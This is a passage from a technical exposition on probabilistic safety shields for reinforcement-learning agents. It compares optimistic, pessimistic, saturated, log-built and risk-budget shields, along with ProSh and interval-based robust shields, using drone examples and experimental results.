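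The theorem also shows that memory does not solve the problem that Junges and colleagues found when merging safe policies into a multi-strategy. A shield with memory that allows two policies also allows every policy that follows the first on some branches and the second on others, and such a mixture can exceed the limit.

The conflict arises even for the drone with two crossings if it decides by coin toss whether to take the first shortcut. Its risk limit is p = 0.2, and its risk is 0.1 if it takes no shortcuts. The coin toss adds 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.045. The drone reaches the second crossing by the shortcut with probability 0.45 and by the detour with probability 0.5. Taking the second shortcut on only one of these branches adds 0.0405 or 0.045, which keeps the total below 0.2. Taking it on both raises the total to 0.2305, which exceeds the limit.

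### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

A shield that follows only one branch needs an assumption about how the agent acts on the others. Heck and colleagues define two such shields. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on every other branch, and the pessimistic shield assumes that it acts as dangerously as possible.

The pessimistic shield also uses V_max(s), the largest probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s under any policy, and Q_max(s,a), the largest such probability after first taking action a in s. For an agent that chooses its actions at random, let d be its probability distribution over the actions in s, and let Q_min(s,d) and Q_max(s,d) be the averages of Q_min(s,a) and Q_max(s,a) weighted by d.

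Each shield keeps a running tally. At every step k of the run, including the choice the agent is now proposing, it adds one term:

risk tally = Σ Pr(k) · (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)),

safety tally = Σ Pr(k) · (V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k)).

Here s_k is the state at step k, d_k is the agent's choice there, and Pr(k) is the probability of reaching that point along the path the run has taken. The risk tally measures how much riskier the agent has been than the safest policy. The safety tally measures how much safer it has been than the most dangerous one. The rules are:

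- The optimistic shield allows the choice if the risk tally is at most p − V_min(start).
- The pessimistic shield allows the choice if the safety tally is at least V_max(start) − p.

Otherwise, both restrict the agent to the safest actions, those with Q_min(s,a) = V_min(s).

In the five-state example, V_min(start) = 0 and V_max(start) = 1, so both thresholds are 0.5. If the agent proposes the risky action on the left, the risk tally is 0.5 · (1 − 0) = 0.5. This equals the threshold, so the optimistic shield allows the action. The calculation is the same on the right, so the shield allows the risky action there too. The shield therefore never changes the reckless agent's actions, and the agent fails with certainty.

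The safety tally for the risky action is 0.5 · (1 − 1) = 0 on either side, which is below 0.5. The pessimistic shield therefore blocks both risky actions, even for the two agents whose total risk was acceptable.

The pessimistic shield isn't always this strict. V_max is 0.271 at the first crossing and 0.19 at the second, so the drone needs a safety tally of 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. Taking the first detour adds 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081 to the tally, so the drone may then take the second shortcut. Taking the first shortcut adds nothing, so the shield blocks it, although a drone that took only that shortcut would be safe. The optimistic shield allows either shortcut but not both, which is exactly right for a drone that doesn't choose at random.

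### What each shield still guarantees

Heck and colleagues prove that each shield meets one demand in full and the other in a weaker form.

The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, so it is maximally permissive. Its safety guarantee is weak because it ensures only that the choices allowed along any single run match those of some safe policy. Different runs may match different safe policies, and in the five-state example no single safe policy matches all of them.

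The pessimistic shield makes every agent safe. It is only weakly permissive, meaning that it changes a choice only if the agent's choices so far, including the proposed one, are consistent with some unsafe policy. Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to treating the agent as innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to treating it as guilty until proven innocent. A delta-shield can fail both weak guarantees. When p = 0, the optimistic and pessimistic shields both reduce to the classical shield, which allows only actions without risk.

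Both weak guarantees provide little when chance has many possible outcomes, because each term of a tally is multiplied by the probability of its path. Suppose the start leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, each with the same safe and risky actions, and the risk limit is p = 0.01. A risky action then adds only 0.01 to the risk tally, so the optimistic shield allows it in all 100 states, and an agent can fail with certainty despite the 1% limit. The pessimistic shield requires a safety tally of 0.99, but a safe action adds only 0.01, so the shield never allows a risky action.

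Both shields at least take little computation to run, since they only update a single number at each step. Brorholt and colleagues, by contrast, ignore past risk in their recent shield to keep the computation manageable, and they acknowledge that an agent may then reach states where the guarantee no longer holds.

### Saturated shields

In the five-state example, a shield could allow the risky action on the left and block it on the right. This shield is safe, because no agent can then exceed a risk of 0.5, and it is more permissive than the pessimistic one. It blocks the agent that is risky only on the right, because allowing that agent would mean also allowing the reckless one. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning it is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe.

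The mirror image, which allows the risky action only on the right, is also saturated, and there are infinitely many others in between. For any number q from 0 to 1, a shield can allow the risky action with probability at most q on the left and at most 1 − q on the right. The worst total risk is then

0.5 · q + 0.5 · (1 − q) = 0.5.

None of these shields is more permissive than another, since each allows some policy that the others block. The definition therefore doesn't determine a best shield, and the designer must decide where the agent may take the permitted risk, much as Dräger and colleagues do by setting penalties.

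A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit p that some policy can meet. The proof starts with the shield that allows only the safest actions and considers any sequence of safe shields, each more permissive than the last. It first shows that the combined shield, which allows whatever any shield in the sequence allows, is also safe. Suppose the combined shield allowed an unsafe policy. The policy's risk would exceed p within a finite number of steps, which involve only finitely many choices. Each of those choices is allowed by some shield in the sequence, so the most permissive of these finitely many shields allows them all. That shield would then be unsafe, which is a contradiction. Because every such sequence has a safe combined shield, Zorn's lemma, a standard result of set theory, implies that there is a safe shield that no other safe shield exceeds in permissiveness.

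The same argument fails for the robot that must eventually deliver a package, because no finite part of an endless wait breaks that requirement.

The optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield would allow it at that point. The pessimistic shield allows a choice only if every saturated shield would allow it, and Heck and colleagues conjecture that the converse also holds.

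### Building a shield from recorded choices

Zorn's lemma proves that a saturated shield exists but gives no method for finding one. Heck and colleagues approach one step by step, using a log of what an agent has tried to do. Each entry in the log contains a history and the choice that the agent proposed after it. The offline construction works through the log before the shield goes into use:

1. Start with the shield that allows only the safest actions.
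2. Take the next entry and tentatively allow its choice, along with the earlier choices that led to it.
3. Recompute the worst total risk that any agent could now produce.
4. Keep the addition if this risk is at most p, and otherwise discard it. Return to step 2.

Step 3 works backwards from the ends of the recorded histories. At each recorded point, it takes the riskiest choice the shield allows. Wherever the records stop, it uses V_min, because the shield permits only the safest actions there.

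In the five-state example, suppose the log begins with the risky action on the left. Allowing it gives a worst risk of 0.5, so the algorithm keeps it. The next entry is the risky action on the right. Allowing both would raise the worst risk to 1, so the algorithm discards the second. If the entries came in the opposite order, the algorithm would keep the risky action on the right instead.

The order can also affect how much the shield allows. Suppose p = 0.1 and the only risk comes from three choices on separate branches, which would add 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05 to the total. If the 0.06 choice comes first in the log, the shield allows only that one, but if it comes last, the shield allows the other two instead. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the log through another shield first, so that less useful choices don't use up the allowed risk.

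Discarded choices never need to be reconsidered, because later additions cannot reduce the worst risk. The finished shield is therefore as permissive as possible on the log. For every log, some saturated shield makes the same decision as the constructed shield on every entry. Outside the log, the constructed shield remains as strict as the classical one, and it may need infinitely many entries to become fully saturated.

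For agents that choose at random, the construction can allow slightly more than the log contains. If a safe shield allows two choices at some point, it can also allow any random mixture of them and stay safe, because the mixture is never riskier than the worse of the two.

### Updating between runs but not during them

The online construction starts without a log. In the first run, the shield allows only the safest actions. After each run, it adds the choices that the agent proposed, including those it blocked, if it can allow them without the probability of failure exceeding p. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it from the next run onwards. The shield stays fixed during each run and is safe for every agent, so the probability of failure in any one run never exceeds p.

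Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield immediately, so that the agent doesn't have to wait for the next run, destroys the guarantee. With the reckless agent and a shield that has no records, the first run is certain to fail, although the limit is 0.5. If the run goes left, the agent proposes the risky action, the shield calculates a worst risk of 0.5 and allows the action at once, and the agent fails. The same happens if the run goes right.

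Both shields that this update could produce are safe, but chance determines which one the agent gets, and each permits the risky action on the side where the agent has landed. If the update happens only at the end of a run, the side where the shield permits the risky action must be fixed before the next run starts. If the first run goes left, the agent may take the risky action on the left in later runs, but the shield keeps blocking it on the right.

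### The 2026 comparison

Heck and colleagues tested the new shields against the classical shield and both versions of the delta-shield in four simulated models:

- a corridor of 5 by 3 cells, some of them slippery, with a pit to avoid;
- a device that serves as many requests as possible before its battery runs out;
- a drone delivering packages on a 13-by-8 grid with obstacles and a zone where it may hit other drones;
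- a larger version of the drone task on a 21-by-15 grid.

Each model had three agents. One was greedy and ignored risk, one was timid and preferred safe choices, and one acted at random. The limits were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the corridor and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 elsewhere, which makes 36 combinations of model, agent and limit. In every model the agent could avoid all risk, so V_min(start) was 0. The offline shields used a log of one million steps by the same agent.

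The next table shows the results for the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid with p = 0.2. Without a shield, this agent failed with probability 0.240.

| Shield | Choices allowed | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 20.7% | 0 |
| Multiplicative delta-shield | 20.7% | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 20.7% | 0 |
| Offline, memoryless | 23.9% | 0.054 |
| Online | 53.8% | 0.160 |
| Offline | 65.6% | 0.200 |
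| Additive delta-shield | 100% | 0.240 |
| Optimistic | 100% | 0.242 |

The offline shield allowed more than three times as many choices as the classical one and used all of the permitted risk. The online shield came fairly close to the offline one without any data in advance, but it had to block each new risky choice once before allowing it. The two shields at the bottom allowed every choice and exceeded the risk limit.

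The offline shield still blocked a third of the choices, even though removing a sixth of the agent's risk would have been enough. A different order of entries might have made the shield more permissive, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. A greedy agent may also repeatedly propose the same blocked action, which lowers the share of choices allowed without adding any new restriction.

The additive delta-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. The pessimistic shield was practically as strict as the classical one throughout. The optimistic shield was too permissive. In the corridor with p = 0.05, it allowed the random agent practically every action, and the agent failed with probability 0.73.

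The gains from the constructed shields were very uneven. The next table gives the share of choices allowed in some other combinations, with the failure probability under the additive delta-shield in brackets.

| Model and agent | p | Classical | Online | Offline | Offline, memoryless | Additive delta-shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.05 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% (0) |
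| Corridor, greedy | 0.2 | 2.0% | 93.6% | 96.8% | 73.5% | 73.5% (0.125) |
| Battery, greedy | 0.05 | 77.1% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 100% (0.479) |
| Battery, random | 0.2 | 79.8% | 83.1% | 84.1% | 100% | 100% (0.131) |
| Small drone grid, timid | 0.2 | 55.4% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 64.0% | 100% (0.014) |
| Small drone grid, random | 0.2 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 81.2% | 83.9% (0.052) |
| Large drone grid, greedy | 0.2 | 16.0% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 16.0% | 91.5% (0.139) |
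| Large drone grid, random | 0.05 | 76.2% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 76.2% | 76.4% (0.101) |

In the corridor, the offline shield was almost useless with a limit of 0.05. When the limit was raised to 0.2, it barely interfered. The greedy agent's risk there without a shield was 0.125, so an ideal shield would not have needed to interfere at the higher limit.

Random agents gained the least. On the small drone grid, a million recorded steps did not measurably improve on the classical shield, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history, so the shield can rarely reuse a choice it approved after an earlier one. In the battery model with p = 0.2, the offline shield let the random agent use only 0.006 of the permitted risk, while the memoryless shield correctly allowed everything.

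Elsewhere, the memoryless shields were often much too strict. A memoryless shield that allows a risky action in a state allows it on every visit, so the worst case includes an agent that keeps returning to take it, such as the drone that flies at the gap until it crashes or gets through. On the large drone grid, the memoryless shield allowed the greedy agent no more than the classical shield did, while the offline shield with memory allowed 74%. Heck and colleagues propose a compromise that remembers only the last few steps, but they did not test it.

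The additive delta-shield sometimes did better than all of the constructed shields while staying within the limit, as with the timid agent on the small drone grid and the greedy agent on the large one. These results were lucky in that the shield's rule did not guarantee them.

The failure probabilities for the optimistic and online shields are less certain than most of the others, because they come from simulated runs of at most 50 steps rather than exact calculations. In the battery model, the optimistic shield blocked almost none of the greedy agent's choices, yet the agent failed in only about 16% of runs, compared with a calculated 48% without a shield. This is probably because the simulation missed failures after step 50. The online shield's safety follows from the proof, so it doesn't depend on these figures.

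### Speed, memory and data

Checking a choice takes longer with the constructed shields than with the classical one, because a constructed shield must look up the current history and solve a small linear program to test whether the choice is a mixture of permitted ones. The figures below are for the greedy agent with p = 0.2 on one processor core, and the speeds include simulator time.

| Model | States | Checks per second: classical | Offline | Online | Extra memory: classical | Offline | Online |
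|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 2,700 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 5 MB | 40 MB | 72 MB |
| Battery | 797 | 2,900 | 2,300 | 1,600 | 1 MB | 391 MB | 362 MB |
| Small drone grid | 1,859 | 2,700 | 1,600 | 700 | 2 MB | 229 MB | 432 MB |
| Large drone grid | about 87,000 | 2,200 | 1,800 | 900 | 11 MB | 126 MB | 99 MB |

Memory use depends more on how varied the recorded histories are than on model size. The large drone grid needed less memory than the battery model, even though the battery model has about a hundredth as many states. Dropping the history reduced the battery model's offline shield from 391 to 27 MB.

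On the small drone grid, extending runs from 50 to 200 steps slowed the online shield from about 700 to 300 checks per second, which is still under 4 milliseconds per check. The shield became somewhat faster with experience because it blocked fewer choices and so had fewer updates to make.

The amount of data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing time. In most of the tests with p = 0.2, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps, though the greedy agent on the small drone grid needed more. A simulator can run 40,000 steps quickly, but with runs of 50 steps, a real drone would have to make at least 800 deliveries. *Artifact supplement for "Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs"* (2026) provides the code and original logs for repeating the tests.

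All the agents in these tests had fixed policies. An agent that is still learning changes its choices, but the construction never withdraws a choice it has allowed. The shield could therefore use most of the permitted risk on choices the agent made early on and no longer makes. A designer could discard the old records between runs and build an equally safe shield from recent ones, but the agent would then have to propose its current choices again before the new shield allowed them.

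## Shields that give the agent a risk budget

With a saturated shield, the designer or the order of entries in a log determines which branches may carry the risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Edwin Hamel-De le Court, Francesco Belardinelli and Alexander Goodall let the agent decide. The agent has a risk budget, which is the probability of failure it is still allowed, and at every step it divides this budget among the states it might reach next.

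### How the budget moves

The budget b starts at p. In state s, the agent chooses a probability d(a) for each action a, and also a budget b(s′) for every possible next state s′. These choices must satisfy two rules:

1. Σ d(a) · P(s,a,s′) · b(s′) ≤ b, summing over all actions and next states. On average, the next budget is no larger than the current one.
2. b(s′) ≥ U(s′) for every next state s′, where U(s′) is an upper bound on V_min(s′). The agent cannot promise to be safer than it can be.

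The environment then samples the next state, and the budget that the agent assigned to that state becomes its new b. Since V_min is 1 in a bad state, the agent has to assign a budget of 1 to every bad state that its action might lead to, so risky actions use up the budget.

The drone with two crossings shows the arithmetic. Each shortcut has a crash probability of 0.1, as does the landing, and p = 0.2. If the drone takes the first shortcut, rule 1 becomes

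0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · b(second) ≤ 0.2,

so it can have a budget of at most 0.111 at the second crossing. Taking the second shortcut for certain would need 0.19. If the drone takes the first detour, it keeps its whole budget of 0.2 and can afford the second shortcut. The shield therefore permits either shortcut but not both. A drone that has survived the first shortcut can still use the small remainder by taking the second with a probability of up to 12%, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.2.

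A neural network's output will often break rule 1. In the implementation, the agent names a first and a second choice of action along with the budgets. The shield takes the first choice if the budget covers it. If the budget covers only the second choice, the shield picks between the two at random, giving the first as much probability as the budget allows. If the budget covers neither, the shield uses a mixture of other choices that fits it.

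With p = 0, the shield is essentially the water-tank shield, because every next budget must be 0 and the agent can only enter states where V_min is 0.

### Why the total risk stays within p

The proof shows that an agent with budget b reaches a bad state with probability at most b. The proof first considers a limited number of steps, n.

For n = 0, the agent fails only if it is already in a bad state, where its budget is 1. Suppose the claim holds for n steps, and consider n + 1. After one step, the agent is in some state s′ with budget b(s′), and its risk over the remaining n steps is at most b(s′). Its risk over all n + 1 steps is the average of these risks, which is at most the average of the next budgets. By rule 1, that average is at most b.

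The claim therefore holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching a bad state. Since the agent starts with b = p, its total risk is at most p.

This argument does not depend on how the agent chooses actions, so the limit also holds for an untrained agent and for one that changes its policy during a run.

The agent must also always have a permitted choice. This requires that in every state, some action leads to next states whose average U is no higher than the current U. The agent can then always take that action and assign each next state s′ a risk budget of exactly U(s′).

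### Left or right

In the five-state example, the agent moves left or right with probability 0.5 each. The risky action always fails, the safe one never does, and p = 0.5. The agent must set a budget for each side before it knows which way it will go. Rule 1 requires the budgets to add up to at most 1.

| Agent | Budget needed on the left | Budget needed on the right | Average | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
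| safe on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| risky only on the left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| risky only on the right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| risky on both sides | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

The shield lets all three safe agents act as they wish, but not the reckless one. The proof that no shield is both safe and maximally permissive does not apply here, because it relied on a reckless agent that goes left being indistinguishable from an agent that is risky only on the left. Here the two differ before either has moved: the agent that is risky only on the left needs budgets of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, while the reckless agent needs 1 on both sides. If the reckless agent takes budgets of 1 and 0 instead, the shield allows its risky action on the left and blocks it on the right.

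The two papers do not contradict each other, because they define shields differently. Heck and colleagues define shields that receive only the run so far and the agent's proposed choice. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield is a new MDP whose states include the budget and whose actions include the budgets for the next states, so the agent supplies information about branches that the run may never visit. Heck and colleagues therefore list this method among those that train policies to account for their own safety budget, not among the shields that their theorem covers.

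The theorem applies again if the agent can't choose how to divide the budget. If a designer fixes the division of the whole budget in this example, they get one of the saturated shields. The budget method lets the agent select among these shields at the start of each run.

Other recent methods use budgets that the agent cannot divide freely. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also adds the remaining budget to the state, but updates it by a fixed rule after each transition. *RECREG* (2026) sets a separate risk budget for each time step, and these budgets must sum to at most the overall limit. In the left-and-right example, budgets per time step would rule out the risky action on both sides, because that action by itself has a risk of 1.

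### Which policies the shield admits

If U equals V_min exactly, any safe policy can enter the shield by declaring, for each next state, its probability of failing from there. These declarations satisfy both rules, so the shield does not need to change what the policy does.

A policy needs a small adjustment if its budget at a state depends on how the drone got there, because the shield assigns budgets to next states, not to actions. Suppose the drone tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut, and takes the second only if it took the first. Its total risk is 0.1 + 0.045 + 0.0405 = 0.1855, which is safe. However, it needs a different budget at the second crossing depending on whether it took the first shortcut, and a drone that takes both shortcuts needs a budget of 0.271. The drone can instead ignore how it arrived and take the second shortcut with probability 0.45/0.95 (about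 0.47). It then takes each shortcut as often as before, with the same total risk, and the shield allows the policy.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore proves that an agent can get as much expected discounted reward inside the shield as under any safe policy. The best safe policy may need memory, because rewards are discounted over time but failures are not. The budget is the only memory needed, since some best policy depends only on the current state and budget.

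A wrong declaration cannot make the agent unsafe, but it can waste the budget. If the agent assigns the whole budget to the right but tries to take the risky action on the left, the shield blocks the action. During training, the agent has to learn good declarations by trial and error, as it learns good actions.

### Why the bound must be too high, never too low

Computers usually approximate V_min by value iteration, which starts with estimates of 0 for all states that are not bad and applies the equations for V_min repeatedly. The estimates rise towards the true values, so they are too low if the computation stops early, which is dangerous. If the estimate for the second crossing were 0.09, the drone could assign that budget to it and then arrive with no action that keeps its risk within the budget.

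The shield therefore needs an upper bound. Interval iteration computes a lower and an upper estimate together and stops when they are close. A loop can keep the upper estimate too high. For example, a drone that can hover forever without danger has a V_min of 0, but an upper estimate that starts at 1 may never fall, because the equation for hovering defines the state's value only in terms of itself. Such loops were easy to handle in the models used for the experiments.

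A bound that is too high makes the shield stricter. The drone can take the first shortcut with probability 1 only if 0.1 + 0.9 · U(second) ≤ 0.2, so U(second) can be at most 0.111. The true V_min(second) is 0.1, but if U(second) were 0.12, the shield would permit the first shortcut only as part of a random mixture with the detour.

As U approaches V_min, the best reward available in the shield approaches the best safe reward, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. This condition matters because if p equals V_min at the start, any overestimate there, however small, exceeds p and no shield exists. The theorem describes only the limit, so it doesn't quantify the reward lost to a given error. The loss should be negligible where interval iteration can run to high precision. *Probabilistic Shielding*, the documentation for a software version of the shield, uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵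 in its PAC-MAN example.

### The 2025 experiments

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. They compared shielded PPO with ordinary PPO and with two methods that learn to stay within a limit without a shield. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for failures and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each update to policies that it estimates to be within the limit.

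| Task | States | Steps per run | p | Reward with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.001 | improved, but stayed below 0 |
| Colour bomb, 9 by 9 | 81 | 100 | 0.05 | about 1 |
| Colour bomb, 15 by 15 | 900 | 250 | 0.05 | about 1 |
| Bridge, two versions | 400 | 600 | 0.01 | about 1 |
| PAC-MAN, one ghost | about 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | above CPO and PPO-Lagrangian |

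In the colour-bomb tasks, a robot earns 1 point for reaching a coloured zone and must avoid bombs. In the bridge tasks, it earns 1 point for reaching the far side of a lava field. The robot moves in a random wrong direction 10% of the time in the colour-bomb tasks and 4% of the time in the bridge tasks. The PAC-MAN player collects coins, which the safety model leaves out.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit in every task, during and after training. It learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO in most tasks, and much more slowly in the bridge tasks, where ordinary PPO immediately learned to head straight for the goal. That route was too risky for the 1% limit, so the shielded agent had to discover the bridge in one version and a way around the lava in the other.

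CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the limits, but the shielded agent earned clearly more reward in every task. Very low limits seem hard for these two methods, so Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall also tried a limit of 0.5, with three runs per method instead of ten. CPO then found the best policy in media streaming and the smaller colour-bomb task, staying roughly within the limit but learning much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian didn't find the best policy in either task. In the larger colour-bomb task and both bridge tasks, neither method settled on a policy within a million steps.

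The comparison favours the shield because the shield starts with a correct model of the dangers, whereas CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have to learn about them from failures. It also includes no other shield, so it provides little evidence about permissiveness. The media streaming task hardly tests the risk budget. The agent fills a buffer of data packets, loses a point whenever the buffer is empty, and fails if it uses the fast setting more than 20 times in a run. The agent fully controls that count, so a zero-risk shield would have permitted almost the same behaviour.

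### What the method costs

The budget can take any value between U(s) and 1, so even a model with 81 states becomes one with infinitely many states. The agent has to learn how to act at each budget level in each state, so a table of values no longer suffices unless the designer rounds the budgets.

The agent must also output a risk budget for each possible next state, along with its choice of action. In a grid where a move can end in any of four neighbouring cells, that means four budgets. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that these larger spaces may slow learning.

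This shield is harder to add to an already trained agent than an ordinary shield is. A policy trained without it doesn't output risk budgets, and finding the right ones requires calculating the policy's risk from every possible next state. For a large neural network, this may be as hard as checking the whole policy.

In return, the budget shield requires little computation before training. Earlier exact methods find the best safe policy by solving a linear program that covers both risk and reward. The budget shield needs only the bound U, which comes from the safety-relevant part of the model, and leaves the reward to the learning algorithm.

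That part of the model still has to be correct, or U may be too low. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a related shield from sampled transitions, but its guarantee holds only with high confidence.

### ProSh: a budget without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) works without the model. Its algorithm, ProSh, limits an expected cost instead of the probability of failure. Each unsafe step has a cost, later costs count for slightly less, and the expected total must stay below a limit. Q_min is replaced by a neural network called the backup critic, which learns to estimate the lowest expected cost that can follow each action.

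The agent proposes a probability and a budget for each action, and each budget must be at least the critic's estimate of that action's cost. If the average budget exceeds the current one, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, just often enough to bring the average down to the current budget. Suppose the drone in front of the gap has a budget of 0.05, a crash has cost 1, and there is no discounting. The critic estimates a cost of 0.11 for flying through and 0.02 for going around. If the agent proposes always flying through, the shield makes the drone go around with probability 2/3, since 1/3 · 0.11 + 2/3 · 0.02 = 0.05.

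Without a model, the agent doesn't know which states may come next, so it cannot set a budget for each. ProSh uses a fixed rule instead. In the published version, *ProSh*, by Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), the new budget x′ in state s′ is

x′ = Q(s′) + (y − Q(s,a)) / γ,

where y is the budget assigned to action a, Q(s,a) is the critic's estimate for that action, Q(s′) is its lowest estimate in the new state, and γ is the discount factor for costs. Every next state gets its own estimated minimum plus the same surplus.

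This rule prevents the agent from dividing its budget between the two sides in the left-and-right example. With no discounting and a limit of 0.5, each side receives a budget of 0.5, so the agent can take the risky action at most half the time on either side. Suppose the risky action earns 10 on the left and 1 on the right, and the safe action earns nothing. An agent that can divide its budget assigns all of it to the left and earns 0.5 · 10 = 5 on average. Under ProSh's rule it earns 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 2.75. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that ProSh preserves the best safe reward only when each action has a single possible outcome. For other environments, they suggest learning a function that directs the budget to the states where risk is most worthwhile.

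### How much the guarantee covers

If x₀ is the starting budget and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, then

expected cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ).

This holds throughout training, provided that x₀ is at least the critic's estimate of the lowest cost from the start. However, the bound loosens as the critic's error Δ grows. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the last term 400Δ, so an error of 0.01 adds 4 to a limit of 5 or 10. An error of 0.5 adds 200, which makes the bound useless, since with a cost of 1 per unsafe step the discounted total cannot exceed 200 anyway.

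A designer can start with a smaller budget to leave a margin, but choosing the margin requires knowing Δ. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point to settings in which the error shrinks to zero, such as tabular learning with enough exploration. Nobody can check the largest error over all states for a neural network in a continuous environment. An untrained critic may be very inaccurate, so the guarantee is weakest early in training.

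Random exploration weakens the guarantee further. A separate theorem covers an agent that takes an arbitrary action instead of its chosen one in a small share of steps, which adds a term to the bound. With a share of 1% and γ = 0.995, this term is about 134, far above the limits in the experiments.

### What ProSh did in practice

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six tasks using four kinds of simulated robot, with three runs of about a million steps for each task. They compared it with CPO, a related method called FOCOPS, two Lagrangian methods, and PPO-Saute, which also tracks a remaining budget but uses it to change the reward.

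| Task | Cost limit | Cost under ProSh | Reward under ProSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running | 10 | always within the limit | above CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
| Hopper, one-legged | 10 | always within the limit | below PPO-Saute, similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| Point robot, circling | 10 | within the limit after early training | similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car, circling | 10 | within the limit after early training | slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |
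| Point robot, reaching a goal | 5 | some violations, average below the limit | below CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car, reaching a goal | 5 | average below the limit, with runs varying around it | slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |

CPO and FOCOPS exceeded the limit in all six tasks. The Lagrangian methods did so in most, although one of them matched ProSh on the half-cheetah. Besides ProSh, only PPO-Saute was consistently safe. It earned almost no reward in the two goal tasks but the highest reward of any method on the hopper.

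These costs are far lower than one would expect from the formal bound with an imperfect critic. The experiments therefore support ProSh as a practical way to reduce violations when no model is available. However, its bound is still not a fixed limit on risk, and three runs per task are too few to rule out occasional failures.

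## Shields built from data and the cost of an uncertain model

ProSh learns how risky each action is, but nobody can check how wrong its estimates are. A designer who can sample the environment can instead count how often each action led to each next state, turn the counts into ranges of plausible probabilities, and build a shield that is safe for every value in those ranges. The safety guarantee then holds with a known confidence, but the shield blocks some actions only because there is too little data about them.

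### From counts to intervals

Suppose an action led to a crash in 5 of 100 trials. The natural estimate of its risk is 5%, but the true risk could easily be 3% or 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a range around the estimate. After N samples, the true probability differs from the observed proportion by at most

half-width = √( ln(2/d) / (2N) ),

except with probability at most d.

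A model has many transitions, and one wrong interval can be enough to make a shield unsafe. Designers therefore usually divide the total error probability they accept among all the transitions. With a total of 0.1 and 1,000 transitions, each interval gets d = 0.0001, so the probability that at least one interval misses its true value is at most 1,000 · 0.0001 = 0.1.

With this d, the half-width is about 0.22 after 100 samples and 0.11 after 400, so an action with an estimated risk of 5% has a worst-case risk of about 27% after 100 samples and 16% after 400. A shield with a limit of 20% therefore blocks the action after 100 samples and allows it after 400, although the action itself has not changed. If the estimate stays at 5%, the shield starts allowing the action at 221 samples.

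Halving the width of the confidence intervals takes four times as many samples. Raising the confidence level takes comparatively little extra data, since reducing the total error probability from 0.1 to 0.001 widens the intervals by only about 21% for the same number of samples.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of the same width for a rare event as for a coin toss. Most of the risks that matter for shields are small, so this interval is wider than necessary. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares it with other methods and finds that the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every probability that would not make the observed count too unlikely. The next table compares the two intervals for an estimated risk of 5% and d = 0.0001.

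| Samples | Worst-case risk, Hoeffding | Worst-case risk, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 19% |
| 400 | 16% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 7.2% | 5.9% |

A shield with a 20% limit would have allowed the action after 100 samples if it had used Clopper–Pearson intervals. Some needless blocking therefore comes from the choice of formula and can be removed without any tradeoff.

### The worst case over a whole flight

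An MDP with an interval for each transition probability is an interval MDP. It is a special case of a robust MDP, in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions over next states. To compute risk in such a model, the designer imagines an adversary who picks the worst distribution in the set. The worst-case versions of V_min and Q_min satisfy

Q_rob(s,a) = the largest Σ P(s,a,s′) · V_rob(s′) that the intervals permit,

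V_rob(s) = the smallest Q_rob(s,a) over the available actions a.

The adversary's choice is easy to find by giving every next state its lowest permitted probability and then distributing the rest, starting with the riskiest state.

Take the drone in front of the gap, with 400 samples of each route that happen to match the true probabilities. Going around has a crash probability of 0.02, so its worst case is 0.02 + 0.11 = 0.13. For the gap, the adversary raises the crash probability from 0.1 to 0.21, lowers the delivery probability from 0.4 to 0.29, and leaves the probability of being blown back at 0.5. So

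Q_rob(s, through) = 0.21 + 0.5 · 0.13 ≈ 0.28.

The true value is 0.11. With a limit of 0.2, the shield closes the gap until the drone has about 1,400 samples of each route.

Longer flights are worse because the errors add up. Suppose the drone must fly ten steps along a wall, a gust could blow it into the wall at any step, and the data contain no crashes.

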